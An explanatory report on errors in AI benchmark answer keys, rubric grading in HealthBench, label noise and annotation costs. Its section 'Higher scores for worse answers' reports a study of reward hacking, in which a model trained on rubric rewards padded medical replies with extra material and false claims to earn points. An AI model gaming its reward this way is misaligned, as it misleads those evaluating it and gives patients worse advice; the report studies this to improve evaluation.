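FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve and have answers that a program can check. All but 12 are private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the private ones. Keeping the problems private makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but also means that few outsiders can find mistakes.

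In 2024, Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems and reported errors in about one in 20. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right.

Version 2 of FrontierMath came out on 12 June after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, leaving 338. The share of faulty problems was about the same in Tier 4, the hardest group (19 of 50), as in the other tiers (128 of 300).

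The human review ultimately found more faulty problems than the AI-assisted review had first flagged. The early second reviews probably missed many errors because a reviewer can find a long argument convincing without solving the problem independently. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, which gave reviewers another answer to compare with the key.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every faulty problem in the old version had caused correct answers to be rejected, a perfect solver would have scored only 58%.

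### Six physics benchmarks

A team led from Yale University asked why models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them very capable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks and assign each apparent error to one of three causes:

- **Benchmark error.** The question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the key is wrong. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the two angles are between pairs of stars. The key gave −√2, but neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction can be negative. The right answer is 2 − √2.
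- **Grader error.** The key and the model's answer are both correct, but the grading program rejects the answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.
- **Model error.** The question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.

The table shows how many errors had each cause, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score before and after the corrections. Scores are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which another organisation measured over five.

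| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

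Rigid grading programs, which are fairly easy to replace, caused most of the trouble on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. The trouble on Humanity's Last Exam came almost entirely from the questions and answer keys.

The two scores for Humanity's Last Exam cover different sets of questions. The researchers started with 202 text-only physics questions and gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each. The model failed 98 in every attempt, and the physicists reviewed only those. The researchers then removed the 86 with benchmark errors, leaving 116. The model had already answered 104 of these correctly at least once.

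Removing questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not their keys are wrong. The model's original score of 47.3% on 202 questions amounts to about 95.5 correct answers. The same number of correct answers on the 116 remaining questions would be 82%, slightly more than the 78.7% that the model scored. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the keys were wrong, and the only evidence is the physicists' judgements.

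Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they disagreed about the cause of the failure in 24. In 13 of those, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. The reviewers could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have influenced them. Still, they attributed 86 failures to the benchmark and only eight to the model, so they would have to be wrong very often for the model to be responsible for most of its failures.

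The results for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, are easier to interpret. Experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29 and removed one, so the scores before and after the review cover almost the same set of questions.

### When a model disagrees with the key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, it did not exclude problems that models could solve. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49.

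At first the team counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in every case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so the team accepted answers under each convention the models had used. Writing correct keys for hard problems is evidently difficult, even when nobody selects the problems for being hard for models.

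When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, the key may still be more likely right than wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged 1,140 questions from cybersecurity benchmarks on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with access to web search then examined 998 of them. It found that the key was wrong for 238 (23.8%) and correct for 653 (65.4%), while the other 107 fell into neither group. The checker may have made mistakes too, but replacing all the flagged keys with the models' answers would probably have added far more errors than it removed.

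In the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the reviewers found a benchmark error in 86 of the 98 questions the model had failed. The formula for the filter helps explain the difference, because it also gives the probability that a key is wrong when models disagree with it. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong. If models fail 15% of correctly keyed questions, the key is wrong in only 26% of disagreements. If they fail 1%, it is wrong in 84%. The cybersecurity study included several small models, while the physics audit used one of the strongest available and gave it several attempts. Humanity's Last Exam also probably had a larger share of wrong keys to begin with.

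Disagreement between the models and the answer key is therefore better evidence of an error in the key when the models rarely fail sound questions. This was the case in the item-response audit of preference and reasoning benchmarks, where most flags were correct, but someone still has to check the key.

### Re-checking only the failures

Checking only the questions a model fails saves experts' time, but it biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions and all the answer keys are right. Reviewers look at the 30 failures and mistakenly reject one question in five as faulty. This removes six failures and raises the score from 70% to 74%. If they had reviewed all 100 questions with the same error rate, they would have removed 14 correct answers and six failures, and the score would have stayed at 70%.

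A strict standard has the same effect even if reviewers apply it correctly. If a missing assumption is enough to remove a question, reviewers will remove such questions when the model fails them but never look at the ones it passes. A model can pass a flawed question by guessing which convention the author intended, or by making the author's mistake.

CMT-Benchmark suggests that faults are common even in questions a model has solved. Under the original, unrepaired keys, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 36 of the 50 questions at least once in four attempts. Experts found faults in 30 of the 50, and the model had failed only 14 in every attempt, so it must have solved at least 16 of the faulty ones. The 104 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that nobody re-checked probably contain faults too.

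The bias also affects comparisons between models. On those physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. Ansari and colleagues had removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, which probably gave it an advantage. In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues describe corrections only to solutions that Astra had contradicted. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a mistake that an expert and Astra shared could easily have gone unnoticed.

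Teams could reduce the bias by mixing a random sample of questions the model passed with the ones it failed, and hiding the model's answers and scores from reviewers until they have solved the questions themselves. Reviewing all 202 physics questions would have roughly doubled the number to check.

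## HealthBench: open-ended answers graded against doctors' criteria

Health questions rarely have one right answer. Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. A good reply could start with her fear or with the reasons for insulin, and it could be short or long. No single reference answer resembles every good reply, and a reply could closely resemble the reference and still contain a dangerous dose.

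HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each conversation, instead of an answer key. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make a model fail.

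### How a reply gets its score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a reply should do and negative points for things it should avoid. A grader model judges separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

The insulin question and six criteria below are an example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, but the two replies are invented.

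| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 | Not met | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Advises asking a doctor about the dose | 4 | Met | Met |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 15/22 = 68% | 8/22 = 36% |

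Without the invented information, the second reply would have scored 73%.

### Whether doctors agree that a reply meets a criterion

To check the grader, OpenAI asked doctors to make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. Each judgement was whether one reply met one criterion, and usually two doctors judged each case. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. The published figures therefore imply a kappa of just under 0.4.

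The grader, GPT-4.1, had an average F1 score of 0.709 against the doctors' judgements, with "met" and "not met" weighted equally. Doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed among themselves. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a single doctor, but when two doctors disagree, there is no majority to check the grader against.

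All these judgements concern the 34 recurring criteria that make up the consensus subset. The subset covers 3,671 conversations and uses a criterion only where at least two doctors had validated it. In a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, seven models score between 83% and 93% on this subset, compared with 32% to 60% on the full benchmark. The subset gives more confidence that the criteria matter, but it leaves less room to tell good models apart. The 22.5% comes from these same criteria, so doctors can agree that a reply should meet a criterion and still disagree about whether it does.

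Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information was the clearest source of disagreement between doctors. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Perhaps doctors readily agree that a question is unsettled, but make different assumptions about a patient whose age or symptoms they don't know. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individual doctors, but the data can't show how much because no doctor judged the same case twice.

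### Precise criteria and disputed choices

A precise criterion leaves graders less to decide. Doctors may disagree about whether a reply "gives appropriate safety advice" because their standards differ, but almost anyone can check whether it tells the patient to carry glucose tablets. The detailed hate speech guidelines raised agreement in the same way. HealthBench offers only weak evidence of this effect. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced more disagreement, but wording explained about 1% of the variation, and most of the 34 criteria were evaluative.

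Wording criteria precisely doesn't settle which ones belong on the list. Two doctors could agree that a reply mentions glucose tablets but disagree about whether it should. One might consider the advice essential for anyone starting insulin, while the other might leave it for the clinic because a frightened patient needs reassurance first. Rewording the criterion can't resolve this, because the doctors disagree about what good advice is.

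### GDPval: comparing whole pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing criteria by asking professionals which of several pieces of work is best. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

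For 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked work by models and by a human professional without being told who had made it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess who had made what, partly because work by Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally included the model's name. Work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

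Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the human and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8% agreement, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with experts. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%, so the automatic grader's margin above chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. It agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI still recommends human grading.

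An expert comparing whole pieces of work can penalise a flaw that nobody anticipated, such as a chart that runs off the page, and weigh it against everything else. GDPval's experts also wrote down their reasons, but a verdict alone doesn't show what was wrong. Experts also have to make new comparisons for each new model. Once doctors have written a rubric, a model can use it to grade any number of replies, which makes rubrics much more practical for training.

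### Rubrics as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended reinforcement learning with checkable answers to open-ended questions by using a rubric score as the reward:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if a judge model decides the reply meets it and 0 if not. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked slightly better and removes the need to choose numerical weights.

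The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table compares five versions, and the judge gave a single mark in each.

| What the judge could use | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
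| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and a model could write useful ones if it had a good answer to start from. Training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms over training with a judge that had no rubric. But HealthBench also scores replies with rubrics, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy them. On multiple-choice science questions, which are a fairer test, the relative gain in accuracy was up to 7%.

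### Higher scores for worse answers

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, shows how much satisfying a rubric can differ from answering well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions with rubric rewards. They then used three leading models from different companies to compare its replies with those of the original model. The trained model won on 85.8% of questions when the judges were shown the rubric, but the original won on 78.4% when they were not.

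On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its replies had become longer and contained more false claims. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded a reply for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain points by adding material, with little risk of losing points.

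These results came from training with a fairly accurate grader. With a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker grader often accepted a reply that met only one of two requirements in a criterion. A better grader reduces such false credit, but it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out.

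Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask doctors which replies they preferred or test whether changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem. But the same models judged both comparisons, so the reversal is hard to attribute to their general biases. The reversal also appeared on HealthBench conversations, so a higher HealthBench score after rubric training is weak evidence of better advice.

Adding up points also lets easy criteria make up for missing a crucial one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. The first insulin reply scored 68% even though it didn't tell a woman worried about low blood sugar how to watch for it. One remedy is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the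 model can't tailor its replies to a fixed list.

### Errors that no criterion covers

The same gaps affect testing. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one clinical error at a time, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 altered replies, and in about 80% of their judgements they found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

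The most common result was that the score didn't change. Counting ties as half, the original reply beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, where 50% would mean the rubric scores didn't separate the two. In one example, a reply with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version.

Rubrics caught an error mainly when a criterion mentioned the fact that had changed. A doctor can foresee that a reply might wrongly tell someone with chest pain to wait, but can't list every wrong dose. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped catch 91% of invented evidence, for example, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented. Checking claims by web search found about 78% of the errors in a sample where the rubric had given the original and altered replies the same score. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those claims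 were wrong.

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, existing tests covered clinicians' most common uses of AI poorly, so the new conversations are based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more doctors wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. LLM Reference, a site that lists benchmark results, reports that the standard score is adjusted for length, which should reduce the benefit of padding answers.

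HealthBench Professional's rubrics were reviewed more carefully than HealthBench's, but they were no better at catching planted errors. Farrow and colleagues found that they distinguished original from altered replies barely better than chance. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per conversation, compared with 11 in the study's HealthBench sample, so each rubric probably covers fewer of the facts that could be wrong.

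### Objections and replies

Critics argue that rubrics reward what is easy to list, and HealthBench's results give this some support. Inspect Evals reports that doctors writing without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 49%. The doctors' replies may have been worse, but they were probably also shorter, and 39% of the criteria concern completeness, compared with 8% for communication. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI replies in effect that its rubrics also assess safety, context and when to refer a patient for care. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults than the rubrics in the training study (about 22% compared with 9%), but most of its points are still for including things.

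The weights are also open to challenge, since no measurement shows that a reply should lose eight points rather than four for inventing clinical information. With a penalty of four, the second insulin reply would score 55% instead of 36%. Gunjal and colleagues found that importance labels made little difference in training: a model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Arbitrary choices about single criteria should mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent preference for completeness would not, so the overall balance of points matters more than any one weight.

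Countries also differ in which drugs are available and when patients should go to hospital. HealthBench's designers recruited doctors internationally, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 49 languages. About 22% of the conversations test whether a model adapts to local conditions and resources. This broadens the benchmark but doesn't ensure that the doctor who wrote a rubric knows the user's health system.

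Mutisya and colleagues, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines that carry a date may increase disagreement. Guidelines would make a criterion easier to trace and update, but they also differ between countries, so the rubric would have to specify which one it uses. If the user hasn't mentioned a country, the best reply may be to ask for it.

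## Why harder tasks need more labels and more specific ones

ImageNet began with one label per photograph, while HealthBench's doctors wrote about ten criteria per conversation. Part of the increase comes from rare cases, mistakes and long answers, each of which raises the number of labels a project needs.

### Rare cases

Suppose a hospital wants 100 scans that show a condition found once in 10,000 scans. If it picks scans at random and its annotators recognise every case, it has to label about a million. For a 95% chance of finding at least 100 cases, it has to label about 1.17 million. Even with 100 cases, if a model finds 90 of them, the margin of error on its detection rate is about six percentage points.

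Mistakes on the common items add to the problem. If annotators wrongly report the condition in 1% of healthy scans, a million scans produce about 10,000 false reports and 100 true ones, so only about 1% of the positive labels are right. An independent second reading of the positive scans, with the same error rate, would cut the false reports to about 100, and half of the remaining positive labels would be right.

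A model can reduce the work by selecting which scans annotators read. If it selects 1% of the scans and these include 90% of the cases, annotators need to read only about 11,000 scans. But they never see the cases the model misses, so a test set built this way would have the same verification bias as the CT example.

### Random errors

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the standard analysis of random mistakes, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose each yes-or-no label has a probability η of being wrong. A model whose true error rate is R will then disagree with this share of the labels:

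D = η + R(1 − 2η)

If all the labels are correct, a perfect model disagrees with none of them, and a model that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 10%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the models disagree with 20% and 26% of them, and if 40% are wrong, with 40% and 42%. The better model still disagrees less often, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six and then to two. Detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Telling the models apart takes 2.8 times as much data when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are wrong.

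The full result concerns a learner that picks, from H candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. To get an error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs no more than

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. With 1,000 candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 8,500 examples with correct labels, 23,500 if 20% are wrong and 212,000 if 40% are wrong. The proof assumes that one candidate is completely right, and that every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half and independent of the others. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so in the worst case no method can avoid the extra data, even on a quantum computer.

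A team could instead pay several people to label each item. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) calculates that this costs more in total. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Training on these votes takes 1.6 times as many items as training on perfect labels. With three labels per item, that is 4.8 times as many labels, compared with 2.8 times as many when each item is labeled once. Labeling each item once is therefore cheaper if new items cost nothing. Repeated labels make more sense if items are scarce or if the labels will be used for testing. This is consistent with Google's study of retinal photographs, where extra grades helped in the tuning set but not in the training set.

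### Errors with a pattern

More data doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share. Suppose annotators misread a dialect and label every harmless remark in it "toxic". A model that makes the same mistake then fits the labels better than a perfect model does, and adding more of these labels makes training more likely to produce the mistaken model.

Extra data can help even when mistakes are more common on some items than others. Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which hard items have a higher error rate than easy ones but every rate is below one half. The right label is then the more likely one for every item, so a perfect model is still expected to disagree with the fewest labels. The dialect example breaks this condition because the annotators always mislabel those comments.

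Deliberate tampering can do far more damage. If an adversary can change both the inputs and the labels of about 1% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error rate below 1%.

### Answers with many parts

If an answer has ten parts and each part's label is right 97% of the time, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) that at least one label is wrong. With 50 parts, the chance is 78%. PRM800K, the set of labelled mathematical solutions, has more than ten labels per solution.

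This assumes the mistakes are independent. If they cluster in the same answers, for example because one annotator was tired, fewer answers contain a mistake. If all ten labels are always right or wrong together, the figure is 3%. Independence also determines how much voting helps. A majority of three independent annotators on each part would cut the 26% to 2.6%, at three times the cost.

These errors matter most when an answer counts as correct only if every part is correct. When a model trains on each step separately, only 3% of the steps have wrong labels.

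### More items or more raters

A team that can afford 1,000 labels could collect one label for each of 1,000 items, or 20 labels for each of 50. If it wants an average over all items, the variance of its estimate is roughly

V = s²_items / N + s²_raters / (NK)

where N is the number of items, K is the number of raters per item, and the two s² terms are the variance between items and between raters of the same item. With NK fixed, only the first term changes, and it falls as N rises, so more items are better. But if the team wants to know how opinion divides on each item, it needs more raters, which is why ChaosNLI collected 100 labels per sentence pair.

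Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulation to find the best way to divide a budget when comparing two models:

1. Estimate from a real dataset how opinions vary between items, and use this to create imaginary items.
2. For each item, draw K ratings from people and K from each model. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution as people's, while model B's are partly random (30% in the results below).
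3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and calculate how easily a difference as large as the one between A and B could arise if the models were equally good.
4. Try different values of N and K, and find the smallest total number of ratings that reliably shows A to be better.

The table gives that total and the number of raters per item that worked best with it.

| Dataset | Matching the majority answer | Matching the spread of answers |
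|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

The tweets are an exception in the first column, probably because a few ratings seldom reveal the most common of 12 answers.

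Based on these results, Korn and Welty of Google Research recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) using more items to measure the majority answer and more raters, often over ten per item, to measure the range of opinion. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team divides them well between items and raters, and that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. That warning applies mainly to measuring the range of opinion, since one or two raters were best for the majority answer in three of the four rows.

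The figures for the spread also warrant caution, because at 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. Eight comments are enough in the simulation because model B is worse in the same way on every item. A real model might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments might include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

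The simulation also treats each rating as independent, although a strict rater is likely to be strict on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by resampling real ratings. For the toxic comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, including agreement with the majority. They recommend using more raters than usual.

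### Why labels become more specific

The label "wrong" doesn't show a developer what to fix. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained language models on school mathematics and had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into errors of format, calculation and reasoning. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 training examples, while calculation and reasoning improved with thousands more. A developer who only counted wrong answers would not know that extra examples had stopped improving the formatting. HealthBench's separate criteria likewise show whether a reply failed on safety or on tone.

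Finer labels also increase the number of examples that need labeling, because they split common categories into rarer ones. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and 1% of toxic comments are threats. A team that wants 100 toxic comments needs to label about 2,000, but a team that wants 100 threats needs to label about 200,000.

Annotators must also distinguish each new category from the others. Two categories form one pair, five form ten, and the Mars terrain project's original 14 form 91. Annotators will never confuse most of these pairs, but the guidelines need a rule for each pair they do confuse. Annotators discover some of these cases only while labelling, as they did with toy guns and mirror images when relabelling ImageNet.

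### What expert labels cost

Labels that require specialised knowledge cost more, which makes it harder to buy more of them. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a worker in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. It also reports that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, offered $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology, because judging stronger models takes more specialised knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers.

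Specialists also spend longer on each item. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a marketing writer who joined a project run by Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to the feature, AI companies need professionals to define what a good result is in work such as financial analysis because there is no automatic test for it.

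If an expert is paid $50 an hour and takes three hours to label an item, that label costs $150, as much as 1,500 crowd labels at ten cents each. Having experts label a million items to find a rare case would cost $150 million, so a team has to choose which items the experts see.

Most of these figures are advertised rates, which don't show how many hours of work people get. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists platforms offering between $24 and $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance in December 2026. The reports show that specialist work grew between 2024 and 2026, but not what share of all labelling it makes up. AFP's report suggests that specialist work has added to low-paid crowd work rather than replaced it.

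### Learning from mostly wrong labels

In some experiments, label quality seems to matter little. For *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised more than 90% of test digits. With ten random labels per correct one, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was above 85%. With five, the right answer was among a network's top five guesses for more than 70% of ImageNet pictures.

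Random labels are sometimes right by chance. In the digit experiment, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits received about 10. So the right answer was still the most common label, and the network could learn it from many similar images.

The experiments also support the view that noisier labels require more data. With ten random labels per correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 in all, to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. With 50, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all. Performance also dropped when one wrong label became about as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, some networks can tolerate error rates of up to (K − 1)/K for K categories, or 90% for ten. But this holds only if mistakes are spread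 evenly across the wrong categories. More data labeled the same way would not correct a systematic error, such as the kayaks labeled "canoe" in ImageNet.

### Small sets of chosen examples

Pretraining can also reduce the number of labels a new task needs. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection that nobody has labelled for the task. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a pretrained model and trained it further on only 1,000 chosen questions and answers, most of them from online forums and a how-to site. Crowd workers judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer its replies to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples. In a separate test, selecting forum answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues conclude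 that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that later examples mainly teach them a style.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on questions with checkable answers. A model trained on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems, while the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA-trained model's replies to these problems 84.4% of the time. Preference tests can therefore reward style over correctness, which weakens LIMA's main evidence. Both models were trained on 1,000 examples, so the comparison shows that examples need to suit the task, not that more are needed. However, accuracy also kept rising as the training sets grew to thousands of examples. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells labelled data and benefits from such findings, but they used public benchmarks that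 others can check.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to settle the argument in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. When the model had only been pretrained, the best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes, but further training greatly reduced this. The measure leaves out the labels and computation needed to find the program, so a short program may still require many labels.

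Other small datasets also depend on work done elsewhere. *LIMO* (2025) reports 94.8% accuracy on the MATH competition problems after training on 817 examples. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that other reasoning models wrote candidate solutions to 2,125 problems, from which the researchers selected the best 800 or so. Such synthetic labels are cheap, but they depend on the training of the models that wrote them. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on all 8,523. The selection method uses the rewards a model earns on the problems, so it probably still needed an answer key for the full set.

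### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Synthetic labels usually come from a strong model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the opposite case, because they expect people to have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
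2. Train a stronger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the stronger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The share of the gap recovered is (student − supervisor) / (limit − supervisor), where the limit is the score from step 3. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the limit is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

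| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students can outperform their supervisors because pretraining has already taught them much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly show them which task to do. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on every task, and the results were worst on preference data, which developers use to train assistants.

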